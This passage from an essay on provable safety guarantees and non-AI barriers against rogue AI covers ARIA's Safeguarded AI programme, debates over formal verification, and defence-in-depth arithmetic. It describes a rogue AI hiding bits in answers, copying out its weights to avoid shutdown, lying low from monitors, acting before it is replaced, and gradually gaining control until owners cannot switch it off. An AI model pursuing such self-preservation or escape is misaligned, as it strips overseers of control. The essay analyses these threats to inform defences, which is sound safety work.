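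A verifier can also restrict what an untrusted AI communicates through its answers. Suppose 1,024 delivery schedules all meet a company's requirements. The AI could choose among them to pass 10 bits to an accomplice who sees the schedule. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit.

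### What people have built since

The main attempt to build this kind of system is Safeguarded AI, a program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led it from its start in 2024, and Ammann has since taken over.

The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA changed the plan substantially in November 2025, when it dropped the part that would have trained specialized AI models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and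 checking models, specifications and proofs.

ARIA later canceled the second phase of its work on physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity. It had assumed that companies might keep the riskiest AI from general release, so that people could normally use it through a gatekeeper. AI progress had proved that assumption wrong. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which sets out the new plan, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

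Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a proved firewall for the internet links that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires. By September 2026 the program was taking applications for cybersecurity projects on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. It had also invited teams to apply for funding to attack verified systems. One of its remaining physical projects is modeling drug supply chains, using interviews with more than 80 people who work in them. The program ends in late 2027.

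Private investors are also funding formal verification. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports on a company that plans to check code in many programming languages and publish its basic libraries. Clark Barrett, a coauthor of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, is one of its founders, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

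Most of this work is on software. ARIA dropped its physical projects for reasons other than guarantees failing there, so the change isn't evidence against guarantees for physical systems, though it does mean there will be less new research showing whether they work.

### Proofs about a world that nobody can model

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander had no internal flaws, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Proofs are more useful as a defense than this comparison suggests, because nobody was attacking the lander. A remote attacker can't tear a parachute and has to come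 in through software or people.

The objection is stronger for biology. Dickson writes that to prove a new virus harmless, someone would have to simulate it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data for a whole-body simulation are missing too. Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but doubts that it will supply the models and measurements in time, before superhuman AI arrives.

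Even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer has to know that the proof describes the machine they have. Dickson thinks checking this would take constant physical inspection. Signed reports from the machine's chip could replace some inspections, but attackers have already forged such reports.

Omohundro replies that nobody proposed simulating bodies. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the machine would be able to make only those. The proof would need to cover only the comparison with the list and the hardware that enforces it. This is a good answer because it replaces an impossible question about biology with an easy one about matching text. But the list would hinder researchers, whose work often needs sequences that no board has seen. The proposal also doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, and Omohundro notes that anybody can use today's machines to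 make anything.

Ammann proposes a check that could handle new sequences. A computer would pair every protein a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and test whether each pair could let the virus in. If there were 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, it would test 90,000 pairs, which takes far less computation than simulating a body. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, since they enter cells too, and it would miss crop diseases and toxins that do their damage without entering cells. Ammann concedes that the broader plan is beyond current abilities.

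Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers proofs about biology wildly beyond the state of the art. Hatfield-Dodds supports formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on making AI itself safe. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposals "vaporware" and complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility but to AI in general when discussing importance.

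That complaint seems fair. Proofs about software have advanced a great deal since then, but proofs about bodies or societies have made no comparable progress. Ammann's claims are more modest than those in *Provably Safe Systems*. Ammann says guarantees suit domains that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and are meant for AI that could help criminals cause a catastrophe but isn't capable enough to discover and exploit new physics.

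Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can examine them. This is a sound reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them accurate.

### Attackers choose the open route

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rogue AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster by breaking into computers, 50% by sabotaging a plant and 40% by persuading people. Defenders then harden the first two routes until each works only 5% of the time. If the AI picks a route at random, its chance of success falls from 50% to about 17%. If it picks the best route, it switches to persuasion, and its chance falls only from 60% to 40%.

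The strongest objection to relying on non-learned defenses is that the attack routes they cover worst are open to any AI that people talk to or employ. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that security depends on the weakest link and conclude that proofs have to cover everything. If proofs can't cover everything, the weakest-link premise counts against their plan.

Most plans need several steps, however, whereas the objection assumes that each route leads all the way to the harm. A laboratory worker who has been persuaded to make a virus still needs equipment and a DNA sequence, and may have to buy from a supplier who checks licenses. If a plan has three steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it succeeds 51% of the time. If defenders reduce one step's success rate to 20%, the plan succeeds only 13% of the time, even if the other two steps are unchanged.

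The best steps to harden are therefore the ones that many plans share. Almost every plan that a rogue AI could carry out over months requires it to keep running somewhere its developers can't switch it off. A model still inside its developer's data center would have to get its weights out to do that. Isolating the weights helps defend against every route in the table, including persuasion.

### What delay is worth

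A barrier that an attacker eventually gets past can still be useful if somebody notices the attempt. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each day of detecting an attack in progress. They would catch a 10-day attack 40% of the time and a 60-day attack 95% of the time. These chances are lower if the AI can lie low, since that reduces the daily chance of detection.

How long a measure delays an AI depends on what causes the delay. Tedious work, such as reverse-engineering a controller, slows an AI far less than it slows people. But a 72-hour hold on a payment lasts 72 hours for any attacker who can't cancel it. The same goes for a courier's journey, or for a bandwidth cap that makes copying out a model's weights take 100 days. Defenders who want time should therefore choose delays that extra work can't shorten.

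Barriers can also make AI monitors more useful. If an agent took 100,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, staff would face about 1,000 false alarms a day and would soon ignore most of them. If permissions, spending limits and a formally verified kernel ensured that 95,000 of those actions couldn't do lasting harm, the monitor would have to watch only the other 5,000 and would raise about 50 false alarms, which people could investigate. The monitor might still share the agent's blind spots, but fewer dangerous actions would be left for it alone to catch.

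Ammann's plan uses monitors in a similar way, to compare what happens with what the world model allows and switch to a backup if the two differ. A guarantee is only as good as its world model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. This is a reply to Hatfield-Dodds's objection that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

### A middle view

A middle view, between the hope of proving everything and the belief that barriers only redirect attackers, is that the balance between attack and defense differs from field to field. Attackers probably have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, where proofs that are easy to produce could shift the balance toward defenders. Nobody knows whether AI will help manipulators or their targets more. On this view, defenders need many imperfect layers of protection, some of which will be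 AI systems that follow their operators' instructions.

Defensive AI has to obey the law, while a rogue AI can run on stolen servers and pay helpers with stolen money. Defenders have advantages too, such as public trust and the cooperation of governments. But if a defensive AI finds a rogue copy on somebody else's computer, it may need the owner's permission or a police order to shut the copy down. Barriers that don't use AI models mostly avoid this problem. A relief valve or a data diode needs no authority over anyone else's machine because the owner installs it in advance on their own property, and it works in the minutes when a court order would come too late.

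Barriers that do not depend on AI models are most useful against a sudden attack. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months may decide to act before it is sure of winning. It would have to use whatever weaknesses exist at the time, most likely in software, networks and equipment, where proofs, air gaps and mechanical trips work best. Each failed attempt would also warn people that something was wrong.

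These measures are much less effective against an AI that gains power gradually. If a model does its work well for years, its owners could give it more accounts, larger budgets and control of more equipment. It would not need to bypass any security, and by the time it misused its position, the owners might depend on it too much to switch it off. Owners can guard against this by deciding in advance what no AI may control, and by building that limit into hardware or into rules that take many people to change. But they will have a commercial reason to loosen the limit each year that nothing goes wrong.
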